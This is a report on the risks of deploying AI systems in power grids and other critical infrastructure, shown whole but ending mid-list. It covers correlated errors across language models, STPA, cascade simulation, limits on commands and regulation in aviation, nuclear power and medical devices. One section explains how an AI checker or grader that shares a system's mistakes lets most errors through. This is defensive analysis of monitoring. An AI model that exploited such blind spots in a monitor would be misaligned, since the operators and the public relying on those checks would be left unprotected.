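Farmers who all plant the same crop can lose everything to one disease. Computer scientists borrowed the word "monoculture" for organisations that all rely on the same software, and at first worried mainly about unexpected shocks like that disease. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that a shared algorithm can make decisions worse even without a shock, and even if it is more accurate than what it replaces.

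In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can use its own human evaluator or an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available.

Suppose there are three candidates, worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. The evaluators put the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm 60% of the time. Their errors follow the Mallows model, a standard description of imperfect rankings. The table gives the average value of a firm's hire.

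| | Rival uses an evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses an evaluator | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 1.277 | 1.236 |

A firm hires better people with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both firms adopt it. Each then gets 1.236, less than the 1.241 it would have got if both had kept their evaluators. When the firms share a ranking, the one that chooses second takes the second name on the list. With a separate ranking, it might notice a good candidate whom the other firm underrated.

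The loss in this example is less than half a percent, and it would disappear if the algorithm were somewhat more accurate. The theorem shows that such losses are possible under certain conditions, not that they are common or large. Raghavan has since argued, in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026), that people worry too much about monoculture. Hedden and Raghavan note that if the number of jobs is fixed, a shared algorithm leaves no more people unemployed than a variety of algorithms would, and that it may make discrimination easier to find and correct. They accept that variety can bring more information to a decision, but add that a single system could, if feasible, combine several algorithms and do at least as well.

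The argument about jobs does not apply to power networks, because the number of failures is not fixed. If the system at one of the 50 utilities makes a severe error in a storm, the systems at the other 49 are no less likely to make one. The argument about finding mistakes applies quite well, though. A fault that one utility discovers in a shared model can be fixed at all 50, provided it appears at one of them before it appears at the rest.

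Buying from different vendors may not be enough to avoid monoculture. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) extended the concern to systems that share only some components, such as training data or an underlying model. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) analyses what happens when several models learn from one dataset, which may contain no examples of a rare kind of case.

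If a dangerous combination of two faults and a failed sensor occurs in one switching decision in 10,000, a year's record of 20,000 decisions has about a 14% chance (0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰) of containing no examples of it. If five vendors all train on the same record with no examples, none of their models can learn the combination from it, and all five may fail when it occurs. If each vendor has a separate record of the same size, the chance that all five records lack the combination is about 1 in 22,000.

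If a case is missing from the training data, retraining on the same data won't add it. But Cohen and colleagues show that retraining can help when an error depends on random choices made during training, which differ from one model to the next. Engineers therefore need to know why a model failed before they can say whether another model trained on the same data would be a useful backup.

### Whether different models make the same mistakes

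Language models from different companies share many of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and the other with 71. For every pair of models, it counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer to the questions they both got wrong.

| | Same wrong answer, on average | Expected from random guessing |
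|---|---|---|
| 349 models, 12,032 questions | 42% | 13% |
| 71 models, 14,042 questions | 60% | 33% |

Pairs of models from the same company agreed more often. Pairs of more accurate models also agreed more often, even after the researchers accounted for shared companies and, where known, shared designs. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both missed, though neither company has announced any connection between them.

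Some of this agreement comes from the test questions. A well-written test includes tempting wrong answers, which will lead models with nothing else in common to the same mistakes, so random guessing is a low baseline. But a shared mistake does the same harm to someone who relies on two models, whatever its cause.

Forecasting provides weaker evidence. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. Spiro compares this with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. But some correlation would appear even if the models shared no flaw, because an event that surprises one forecaster usually surprises the others. For example, if three people each give a fair coin a 50% chance of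 landing heads, their errors over many tosses are perfectly correlated.

In September 2026, Tieman and Markou, in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to predict which models will fail together. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well a compression program could shrink two models' answers together. For answers x and y, with compressed sizes C(x) and C(y), the distance is

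(C(xy) − min{C(x), C(y)}) / max{C(x), C(y)}

where C(xy) is the compressed size of the two answers joined together. If each answer compresses to 100 bytes and the two together to 200, they share no structure and the distance is 1. If the pair compresses to 150 bytes, it is 0.5. Tieman and Markou then scrambled the order of the bytes in each answer and measured again. This let them remove the part of the distance that came only from the answers' length and choice of characters. What remained was a measure of how differently the models construct their answers.

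The measure predicted which pairs of models would give the same wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. The correlation was modest, averaging −0.22 after adjustment for the models' accuracy and for how much their answers differed in meaning. When the new measure was held fixed, differences in meaning no longer predicted fewer shared errors. Two models can therefore express different opinions in conversation and still be likely to fail on the same questions.

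Choosing models by this measure helped a little. When groups of five models decided by majority vote, the most varied groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, about a tenth fewer than the 12.7 given by equally capable groups. Tieman and Markou think the gain was small partly because current models don't differ much. They tested single questions with definite answers and leave open whether the result holds for agents that use tools and exchange messages, where shared errors could compound.

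### Using one model to check another

A vendor might propose a second AI model to check the switching system. The checker would decide every case itself, and the dispatchers would take over whenever the two disagreed. If the checker is also wrong 0.5% of the time and the errors are independent, both models will be wrong in one decision in 40,000 (0.5% × 0.5%). If they chose the same wrong action in a third of those cases, one bad decision would get through about every six years.

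Suppose instead that the checker is wrong in 40 of the system's 100 bad decisions and chooses the same wrong action as the system in 60% of those 40. The 40 is an assumption, and the 60% comes from the multiple-choice results of Kim and colleagues.

| Decisions a year | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Bad decisions by the system | 100 | 100 |
| Bad decisions the checker misses | 0.17 | 24 |
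| Cases passed to the dispatchers | 199 | 136 |

The check is still worthwhile because it catches 76 bad decisions and gives the dispatchers only 136 extra cases. They would get about three of those wrong even if all were as hard as storm decisions. But multiplying the two error rates in a safety argument would understate the number of missed errors by a factor of more than 100. The severe errors could be even more likely to get through if they occur in unusual cases that are hard for both models.

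Using one model to grade another before deployment raises the same problem. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark the others, the grader overrated less accurate models because it marked an answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It often overrated models from its own company even more. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. A vendor that uses a model to judge 3 million simulated decisions therefore has to compare a sample of the model's judgments with engineers' judgments.

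The vendor should measure how often the checker fails on the cases where the system fails, as well as how accurate each is overall. Another reviewer that makes the same errors adds only what Tieman and Markou call "nominal redundancy". A checker of a different kind, such as the interlock that blocks power to a line with a registered crew, is less likely to share the model's mistakes.

### Whether some accidents are inevitable

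Adding safeguards to a system can also create new ways for it to fail. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them. The encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* sets out the theory, which depends on two properties.

- In an interactively complex system, failures can combine in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot quickly understand. A university is complex in this sense and an assembly line is not.
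- In a tightly coupled system, one part's trouble reaches the others before anyone can intervene, and there is little slack or substitution. A dam is tightly coupled, whereas a university can find another teacher.

Nothing that people build is perfect, so small failures are always occurring. In a system with both properties, some of these failures will eventually combine to defeat the safeguards. Perrow developed the theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where four failures coincided. Operators could easily have handled any one of them alone, and one was in a newly installed safety device. Perrow concluded that society should abandon, shrink or redesign such systems if an accident could be catastrophic.

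Normal accident theory covers fewer disasters than its name suggests. It excludes the accidents at Bhopal and Chernobyl because they resulted from large, avoidable mistakes. The theory also cannot be used to predict how often normal accidents will happen, so a long safe record cannot refute it, and a utility cannot use it to calculate a risk.

Researchers at Berkeley replied by studying organisations that seemed safer than such theories allowed. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes flight operations on American aircraft carriers. It found that the crews performed very well, even though they were young and mostly inexperienced and half the officers left each year. The group also studied air traffic control and the electricity grid of Pacific Gas and Electric, a Californian utility (Psych Safety, *Working in Practice But Not in Theory*).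 High-reliability research attributes this performance to training, constant learning from mistakes, backup, and a commitment to safety at every level.

Dulac and colleagues criticise both sides, and argue that the high-reliability researchers chose systems without the properties that worried Perrow. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers divided the sky into sectors and kept aircraft far apart, which loosens the coupling. The high-reliability researchers themselves wrote that people in these organisations have nearly full technical knowledge of their work. Reliability can also be specific to one activity. Pacific Gas and Electric later pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter over a 2018 wildfire that one of its power lines started.

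Dulac and colleagues object that Perrow considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy. They agree that redundancy can backfire. In 1966 a piece of metal added for safety to a reactor in Michigan broke off, blocked the coolant and caused part of the core to melt. But engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design, loosen the coupling between parts or limit the consequences of a failure. Lifeboats, for example, limit the consequences of a sinking without anyone having to predict its cause.

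This seems the most useful position for a utility to take. Perrow's chart already places power grids among tightly coupled systems, and adding a learned model makes a grid more complex, because nobody comes close to fully understanding how the model decides. Good training and a strong safety culture would help, but the evidence that they work comes mostly from technology that its operators understood well. The utility can compensate by loosening the coupling. It could keep enough spare capacity to survive the loss of any one line, install updates in one district at a time, and limit how many switches the system may operate before a dispatcher must confirm the next step. These measures cost money and slow operations somewhat, but they also protect against failures that nobody has thought of, which a second AI model might miss for the same reason as the first.

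## How to assess system damage before deployment

To find out how much damage an AI system could do to a utility's wider network, engineers have to study how the system's commands combine with everything else that acts on the network. Testing the system alone is not enough. Engineers have several methods for studying these combined effects, but none finds every danger, so the utility also needs to limit the damage that undiscovered faults could cause.

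### Examining one part at a time

In failure mode analysis, engineers list every part of a system, the ways each part can fail, and the effect of each failure. They often score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores to get a Risk Priority Number. This number can be the same for a deadly fault and a trivial one, as can the product of probability and consequence that Kaplan and Garrick criticised.

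A fault tree starts from a loss and works back to its causes. In the earlier example of a district supplied by three 40-megawatt power lines, engineers write "the district goes dark" at the top of the tree and the loss of each line below it, joined by AND because all three must fail. If each line has a one in 1,000 chance of a fault on a given day, and the faults are independent, the chance of losing all three that day is one in a billion.

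Now suppose the district is using 78 megawatts at 10:55 one evening, 26 on each line. A repair crew needs to work on line 1, so the AI system takes it out of service. The other two lines now carry 39 megawatts each, which the utility's rules for repair work allow. At 11:00, a cheap-rate electricity program turns on 2,000 three-kilowatt water heaters, adding 6 megawatts. Each line would have to carry 42 megawatts, so protective equipment disconnects both and the district loses power.

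The AI system checked the load before it switched, the heaters started on time, and the protective equipment kept the lines from overheating. No component failed, so a failure mode analysis would have no entry for this blackout. The figure of one in a billion is also irrelevant, because the two remaining lines were certain to disconnect once the heaters came on. An analyst could add this sequence to the fault tree only if they had already thought of it.

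The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains that such methods assume that a system's parts operate independently and behave the same alone as they do together. In one of its examples, a car rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. When customers took the cars on a ferry, the devices disabled them, and the ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

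Another example is an aircraft battery whose manufacturer had calculated that its cells would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. The malfunction also shut down power to the valves that should have directed the smoke out of the aircraft. Methods that examine parts separately are still useful for switches and cables, but they are poor at finding dangers that arise from how parts interact.

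### The four steps of STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) looks for ways in which a system could lose control of something dangerous, whether or not a part has failed. Engineers begin by agreeing on the losses they want to prevent, such as deaths, damaged equipment and customers losing power. They then list the hazards that could lead to those losses under the worst conditions. The utility might list three:

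- H1: A line is live while people are working on it.
- H2: The lines in service cannot carry the load.
- H3: A hospital has no mains power and its generator is running out of fuel.

Leveson and Thomas advise against listing a failed part as a hazard, because it is only one possible cause of a hazard and analysts who start with it may overlook others. Each hazard implies a constraint that the design must enforce. For H2, the lines in service must always be able to carry the load.

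Next, the engineers draw a diagram of who controls what, and what feedback each controller receives. The table gives part of the utility's diagram.

| Controller | Controls | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | Staffing, targets and the vendor's contract | Monthly reports |
| Dispatchers | The AI system, and switches by hand | Alarms, line loads and calls from crews |
| AI system | Switches | Present line loads and switch positions |
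| Customer department | Start time of the water heaters | Sales figures and complaints |

The AI system and the customer department both affect the load on the same lines, but neither receives any information from the other.

In the third step, the engineers consider four ways each command could be unsafe. For the command to take line 1 out of service, they might find the following.

| How the command could be unsafe | Example | Hazard |
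|---|---|---|
| Not given | Line 1 stays live when a crew is about to start work | H1 |
| Given wrongly | Line 1 goes out of service when each line is carrying 30 megawatts | H2 |
| Mistimed or in the wrong order | Line 1 goes out of service five minutes before the heaters start | H2 |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Line 1 comes back before the crew has left, or stays out into the morning peak | H1 or H2 |

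Each entry has to state the circumstances, because taking a line out of service is usually harmless.

Finally, the engineers trace the causes of each unsafe command. The AI system took line 1 out of service just before the heaters started because it had data only on the present load. The vendor had designed it that way because the utility's specification required a check only at the moment of switching.

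Other causes lie in the utility's organisation. The customer department had moved the heaters' start time from midnight to 11:00 to attract more subscribers, and no rule required it to tell the control room. Managers also paid the vendor a bonus for reducing the time crews spent waiting for a line, which gave the vendor a reason not to add slower checks.

The engineers also look for reasons a safe command might have no effect, such as a switch that sticks when the AI system tries to restore line 1.

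The utility could respond by sending the heater schedule to the AI system, requiring a load forecast for the whole repair, and having the control room approve the customer department's schedule changes. It could also use the scenario as a test case. Even 3 million simulated switching decisions would not have revealed this blackout unless the simulator included the heaters.

In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) adapt STPA to systems that contain AI. They provide prompts to help engineers find causes specific to AI, and note that an AI system can create a hazard even when it operates exactly as trained.

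The fourth step is harder with a general-purpose model. Engineers can list the few variables that a conventional controller uses, such as whether a line is live, but nobody can fully list what influences a large model's decision, so the analysis may get no further than "the model misjudged the situation". Barrett and colleagues also leave several kinds of system to future work, including those with multiple AI agents and those in which people and AI share control. The handover from System A to the dispatchers is arguably a case of shared control.

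### Whether STPA finds more than older methods

According to the handbook, in every comparison made so far, STPA has found all the scenarios that older methods found and many others, in less time and for less money. In some comparisons, the analysts were not told that the system they were studying had already had an accident, and only STPA found the cause. These comparisons are the most persuasive part of the evidence because the analysts could not work backwards from a known result, but the claim comes from the method's own developers.

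Sulaman and colleagues (2019) applied STPA and failure mode analysis to a car's collision-avoidance system and reported a more even result. Both methods found almost all the types of hazard. STPA found more software errors and failure mode analysis found more component failures, which suggests that a utility should use both.

Google's reliability engineers wrote in 2024 that they had begun to use STPA on the company's services. Their account suggests that the method is practical for very large software systems, but it describes one company's experience and is not a controlled comparison.

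The results of STPA depend heavily on who takes part. If nobody from the customer department does, the diagram may omit the water heaters.

STPA also gives no probabilities. Leveson and Thomas argue that software and people do not fail at random in the way probability calculations assume. That is a good reason not to invent numbers, but a utility that finds 200 scenarios and can afford to address only 50 this year still has to choose among them. It could start with those that lead to the worst losses. Berger's *STPA Guide*, written for the Finnish research institute VTT, offers optional extensions to the method and covers the Risk Priority Number, but using that number would bring back the problem of multiplied scores.

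STPA also has no rule for when to stop. If a system has four controllers with five commands each, analysts must check 20 commands for four types of error, which gives 80 combinations. Each combination may be unsafe in several circumstances and for several reasons. In practice, analysts stop when they run out of ideas or time, so a finished analysis is not evidence that they have found everything.

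### Mapping dependencies

A dependency map records what the AI system depends on and what depends on it. In *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) point out that AI and infrastructure depend on each other. AI is becoming essential to managing power grids, but it also needs electricity, water and telecommunications.

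A system can depend on the same service it helps restore. Suppose a power utility's AI switching system receives its readings through telephone masts with four-hour batteries. In a six-hour blackout, it would have no readings for the last two hours, when the utility needed it to restore power. A map of the system's dependencies would reveal this problem only if someone had recorded how long the batteries last.

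*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) advises infrastructure operators to list their AI components and everything that relies on them, and to ask vendors where the models run and whether they need a constant internet connection. Nine agencies from seven countries, including the American cybersecurity agency CISA, wrote the guidance for operational technology, which means computers that monitor or control physical equipment.

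The map is hard to complete when a component is a general-purpose model, because two vendors may have built their products on the same model or trained them on the same data without telling their customers. Even a complete map does not show what will happen when something on it fails.

### Surviving the loss of any one element

Grid operators plan their networks to survive the loss of any single line, generator or transformer, a rule engineers call N−1. To apply it, they need an accurate model of the network and its loads. A network with 1,000 elements requires 1,000 calculations for each load pattern. Checking every pair of losses would take another 499,500 calculations.

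Applying the rule strictly would have prevented the blackout caused by the water heaters. With line 1 out of service, losing a second line would have put all 78 megawatts on the one remaining line, which could carry only 40. But under the rule, the utility could repair a line only when the district was using 40 megawatts or less, so it might reasonably accept the risk of losing a second line during a short repair.

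The rule also depends on operators noticing the first loss and preparing for the next one. On August 14, 2003, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working without its operators realising. Three major lines touched trees and disconnected within about 36 minutes, although none was above its rated load. The blackout that followed affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada.

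The rule does not fit AI systems well. A failed line is out of service, but a faulty AI system can either stop or keep issuing commands that disconnect many other elements. If it controls 500 switches on the main lines, it could leave them in about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ different arrangements, far too many to check.

The utility can make the check feasible by limiting the system to three switches before a dispatcher must confirm the next step. The number of ways to change up to three switches out of 500 is

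500 + 124,750 + 20,708,500 = 20,833,750

A computer that checks 100 arrangements a second would finish in two and a half days. The engineers would have to repeat the check for different loads and starting positions, but twenty computers could cover twenty such situations in the same time. The result would hold regardless of how the AI system worked or why it failed, as long as the limit itself could not fail.

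### Simulating a cascade

A cascade simulation removes one part of a power network, recalculates the load on the others, and disconnects any that are overloaded. It repeats the last two steps until the network is stable or has lost all power. Suppose four lines carry 30 megawatts each, and one fails. The other three can carry 35, 50 and 70 megawatts. Their loads rise to 40 each, so the 35-megawatt line disconnects. The remaining two then have to carry 60 each, so the 50-megawatt line disconnects. The last line cannot carry all 120, so it disconnects too.

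Engineers can simulate thousands of cases to estimate how much customer load the control room must cut, and how quickly, to stop a cascade.

The simulation needs the limits of each line, the settings of the protective equipment, and rules for how people and software will respond. No formula can describe a general-purpose model's responses, so engineers have to connect the model itself to the simulator. CISA and its partners note that developers usually build randomness into language models. A language model might therefore need 300 runs for each case, while a conventional program may need only one. Even 300 runs without a harmful response would rule out only failure rates above 1%.

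The model may also respond poorly in the cases the simulation is meant to explore. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) argue in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* that AI systems struggle with cascading failures that exceed their training assumptions when they are designed for uncertainty that statistics can represent. Good results in simulations of ordinary storms are therefore weak evidence of how a model would respond to a cascade. A simulated cascade is better evidence, but a real one may include damage and confusion that the engineers did not think to simulate.

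### Stress tests across organisations

After the 2008 financial crisis, supervisors began asking large banks to estimate their losses in the same hypothetical recession. In the first US test, in 2009, ten of the 19 largest banking groups needed more capital, about $75 billion in total. Using one scenario for every bank lets supervisors add up the estimated losses.

An energy regulator could ask 50 utilities what they would do if the vendor of an AI model they all use withdrew it on the first day of a heatwave. Each might plan to hire ten retired dispatchers. The plan would be reasonable for any one utility, but together they would need 500, and the region might have only 60.

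Such a test requires a severe but plausible scenario and honest answers. It leaves out any danger that isn't in the scenario. It also leaves out how each organisation's response affects the others, unless someone calculates those effects separately. The test works better for banks than for utilities because a bank's capital can absorb losses from many causes, while a utility has no single reserve that protects it against every mistake a general-purpose model could make.

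Testing for system damage before deployment also requires someone with the authority to run the test. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, warn that failures can emerge between AI agents and be beyond the reach of any single organisation's controls. They distinguish agents that one organisation governs, agents from several organisations that share agreed rules, and agents in open environments with no central authority. A utility can test its own agents, and an electricity market could make taking part in a test a condition of trading, but nobody can require everyone on the open internet to take part.

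The infrastructure behind AI may need stress tests too. In *From Code to Concrete*, Kolasky calls for them so that one component's failure does not cascade into a system-wide outage.

### Breaking things on purpose

In fault injection, engineers deliberately cause a failure and observe what happens. Netflix built a program that randomly shuts down its servers during working hours, when engineers are available to fix any weakness it exposes. Netflix can do this on its live streaming service because the worst likely result is an interrupted film, but a utility cannot, because it could cut off hospitals.

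CISA and its partners recommend starting on equipment built for testing, then moving to more realistic systems that include real hardware but do not serve customers. An operator should continue on the live system only after sufficient testing on those systems.

The utility could stop the AI system halfway through a sequence of commands, delay its commands, or give it an outdated map of the network. It could also freeze a sensor's reading for a whole night, which is a much harder test than the brief faults in agent benchmarks. In each case, the engineers would record whether the dispatchers noticed, how long they took to regain control, and how many simulated customers lost power.

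The mistakes of a general-purpose model are harder to inject, because nobody can list them all and many would look like sensible commands. Engineers can partly avoid this problem by replacing the model with a program that searches for the most harmful commands the safeguards allow. They do not need to know why a model would issue those commands, and the result remains valid after the vendor updates the model. The test would still miss harm that does not involve a command, such as a false report that sends a repair crew to a live line.

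### Limiting the damage whatever the fault

**Limits on commands.** If each of the 500 switches supplies about 2,000 customers, a faulty system that opened one switch a second could cut off all 1 million in just over eight minutes. If it could open no more than three switches, it could directly cut off only about 6,000 customers, and the exhaustive check would show whether any group of three could start a cascade.

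If each of the 20,000 decisions a year moves one switch, the limit requires dispatchers to give about 6,700 confirmations a year, or 18 a day, and they may start to approve them without looking. Raising the limit to ten would reduce the number to 2,000 a year, but would leave more than 10²⁰ possible arrangements, too many to check.

The utility could divide its network into ten districts of 100,000 customers and give each its own copy of the AI system, so that a faulty copy could control switches only in its own district. But all ten copies may make the same mistake in the same storm, and an overload can still spread from one district to another unless the utility can disconnect the lines between them.

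CISA and its partners recommend another kind of separation, in which the control network sends data out to an AI system without giving the system lasting access to the network. This suits a system that only makes forecasts or recommendations. The switching system needs a way to send commands back, which is one reason it is more dangerous.

The guidance advises operators to set thresholds for returning to older automation or manual control, for instance when an AI system's performance falls below a safe level. It also warns that adding AI "inevitably generates new failure states", so operators' emergency procedures should include instructions for bypassing or replacing the AI system.

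The handover time matters as much as the threshold. If dispatchers take 20 minutes to regain control, the network has to survive 20 minutes with nobody operating the switches. The utility could measure the handover time by fault injection, ideally at night and without warning the dispatchers.

**Different suppliers.** Suppose each vendor has a 1% chance per year of a fault that disables its system everywhere. If one vendor supplies all ten districts, the utility has a 1% chance of losing all ten systems. If two vendors supply five districts each and their faults are independent, that chance falls to 0.01%, but the chance of losing at least five rises to almost 2%. Two vendors are probably still better, since five working districts can help restart the others. The benefit is smaller if the vendors' models make the same mistakes, as many language models do.

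### Official guidance and present use

CISA and its partners say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. Under this advice, a utility should not let a language model decide alone whether a line is safe for a repair crew. A smaller model trained only on switching might be acceptable, but they recommend limiting any AI system's active control of infrastructure without human involvement. They also warn that AI can increase the risk of cascading failure by tying actions more closely together.

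The guidance is voluntary, and it helps operators more with finding risks than with measuring damage to a wider system. It includes a fictional assessment of an AI system that predicts generator failures 30 days in advance. The measures of success are 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and 10% better equipment effectiveness. The only risk it lists is that the operator might replace equipment too early. A fuller assessment would also consider what would happen if the model missed a failure, including at many power stations during a heatwave.

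Pendleton and colleagues argue that AI adoption is moving faster than protection. They compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, and note that utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since. They expect people to have fewer chances to intervene or reverse course as AI gradually replaces human labour, so they want operators to adopt safeguards now, before changes become too difficult and expensive. Limits on commands and separate districts fit this advice because a utility can include them cheaply in a new system but may have to redesign an old one to add them.

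Many current uses are less direct than switching. CISA and its partners describe predictive models that detect equipment problems or estimate when machines will need maintenance, while companies typically use language models in their business systems. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that Santee Cooper, a South Carolina utility, is working with Google on forecasting with AI. It also reports that New York has audited its utilities' use of AI and cited their "growing dependency" on it as a risk.

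A forecasting system can contribute to a blackout even if it doesn't operate any switches. If it underestimated the district's evening load by 6 megawatts, a dispatcher relying on the forecast might take line 1 out of service and cause the same blackout as before. Limits on the AI system's commands would not prevent this, so the utility would have to include the forecast in its analysis of the dispatchers' decisions.

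## What regulators require before approval

A company that buys an AI system for its own use can often decide how to test it, but aircraft makers, reactor owners and medical device manufacturers need a regulator's permission first. The European Union will soon set legal conditions for many other uses. All these regimes require some evidence that a system will perform as expected. They differ more in how they treat long-term impact, damage to a wider system, and vendors' changes to models already in use.

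### Aviation

Aviation regulators tie the permitted probability of a failure to its severity. For large airliners, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the American FAA use roughly these limits:

| Severity | Typical effect | Most failures allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Much more work for the crew, perhaps injuries | 1 in 100,000 flight hours |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million flight hours |
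| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion flight hours |

The utility's target of fewer than one severe switching error per million decisions would be too lenient here. At 20,000 decisions a year, it allows about 2.3 severe errors per million hours, which is 23 times the limit for a hazardous failure.

The rules also cover damage beyond the part that fails. A single failure must not be catastrophic, however unlikely it is, and engineers must look for any single cause of several failures, such as a broken engine blade that could cut several hydraulic lines. This analysis covers only the individual aircraft, not the effect on air travel if a shared fault grounded every aircraft of one type.

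Regulators accept evidence about how engineers developed software instead of a measured failure rate, because no test programme can demonstrate a rate as low as one failure in a billion hours. Under DO-178C, the usual standard in the aviation industry, engineers break each requirement down into more detailed ones, then trace every piece of code to a requirement and a test. Regulators require more of this evidence when the effect of a failure would be worse.

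This method works poorly for learned models. In ordinary collision-avoidance software, an engineer can point to the lines that command a climb and to the requirement behind them. In a neural network, the same command comes from a very large set of learned numbers, and no one wrote any of them to meet a requirement. Measuring how much of the code the tests have run doesn't help either, because the program does the same multiplications for every input. A single test can run almost every line without showing how the program will handle the next input.

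EASA and the FAA both accept that they need something other than traditional design assurance for machine learning. EASA (2026) told a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that requirements may not fully describe a learned system's behaviour, and that this behaviour is inseparable from the data and the learning process. The FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning states that the safety of such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance".

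EASA has gone further in proposing a replacement. In November 2025 it published draft specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. They cover AI that assists people or works in a team with them, and models trained by supervised or unsupervised learning, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to add this general framework to the rules for particular parts of aviation. A draft concept paper from June 2026 extends the technical guidance to reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, and to systems that act with little or no human intervention. In September 2026, EASA still described both documents as proposals.

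Under EASA's approach, a developer declares the conditions in which the system will operate, then shows that the training data represent those conditions and that the model copes with normal, abnormal and extreme cases. EASA would ask for less evidence about a system if something else fully and independently checks its output. This would favour an AI system with a proven interlock over one that acts alone.

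EASA addresses long-term impact mainly through monitoring. It suggests that authorities ask how an operator will detect data drift, declining performance and misuse after deployment. It also warns that people may trust a system too much or too little, and that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. But none of its suggested questions is about how well pilots will fly without the system after using it for ten years.

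The FAA is at an earlier stage. Its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* states that AI must be shown to be safe before it is used in aviation. The roadmap separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting and may weaken its "original safety profile", as quoted in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*. Regulators can approve a fixed model as part of an aircraft's design, but a model that changes itself in flight has no fixed version to approve. A retrained version of a fixed model is a design change, which needs fresh approval if it could appreciably affect safety.

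Unmanned Airspace reported that the FAA also planned a policy statement for late 2024 asking applicants to disclose any use of AI early and agree on a route to certification. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), an American research report, describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence, although its research ended in September 2024.

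### Nuclear power

The nuclear regulators of Canada, the UK and the United States (CNSC, ONR and NRC) published joint principles in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). They say the document is neither a set of requirements nor guidance. Nuclear Engineering International's *UK regulators issue nuclear AI guidelines* reports that the document recommends managing a system based on how autonomous it is and what would happen if it failed. An AI system that sorts maintenance records would therefore need much less scrutiny than one that moves control rods.

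The regulators' briefing for the World Institute for Nuclear Security (WINS, 2024) lists the paper's other subjects, including established safety engineering, human factors, the design of systems that contain AI, and documentation. The regulators also proposed further joint work in the briefing. The paper creates no obligations, so a reactor owner who wants to use AI must satisfy the ordinary nuclear rules.

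Common-cause failure is a major concern in those rules. An American applicant who wants to use digital safety equipment must assess whether one software fault could disable several redundant channels at once. If it could, the applicant must show that the plant would still be safe, for instance because a different kind of equipment can shut the reactor down. Two copies of the same AI model would do little to meet this requirement. As in aviation, though, the analysis mostly does not extend beyond the plant.

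Long-term impact gets more attention in nuclear power than in most industries. British and Canadian operators review the safety of a whole plant about every ten years, covering staff and organisation as well as ageing equipment. Such a review could find that staff had lost skill since an AI system was introduced, but it might find this nine years after the loss occurred.

A long-standing American rule known as 50.59 lets owners change a nuclear plant without prior approval unless the change fails one of several tests. For example, the change must not create the possibility of a type of accident that nobody has analysed, or more than minimally raise the likelihood that safety equipment will malfunction. These tests are demanding for a retrained model, because the owner has to know what new mistakes it might make. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations within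 18 months, so owners need to check which version of the tests applies.

The three regulators wrote, in a passage quoted by MeriTalk, that AI development is "somewhat antithetical to the slow and methodical change process" of the nuclear industry. A vendor that releases a new model every three months could easily produce several versions while a regulator is examining the first.

### Medical devices and updates approved in advance

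Most manufacturers get a medical device onto the American market by showing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it is substantially equivalent to one already there. Makers of the riskiest devices must provide evidence, usually from clinical trials, that their devices are safe and effective. A later change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally requires a new submission.

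In 2022 Congress created an exception, the predetermined change control plan. A manufacturer submits the plan along with the device, and if the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without asking again. The FDA's final guidance for AI, from December 2024, recommends three parts:

- a description of each planned change, such as making the software work with a new type of scanner
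- a protocol stating which data the manufacturer will use, how it will retrain and test the model, what results count as a pass, and how it will release the update
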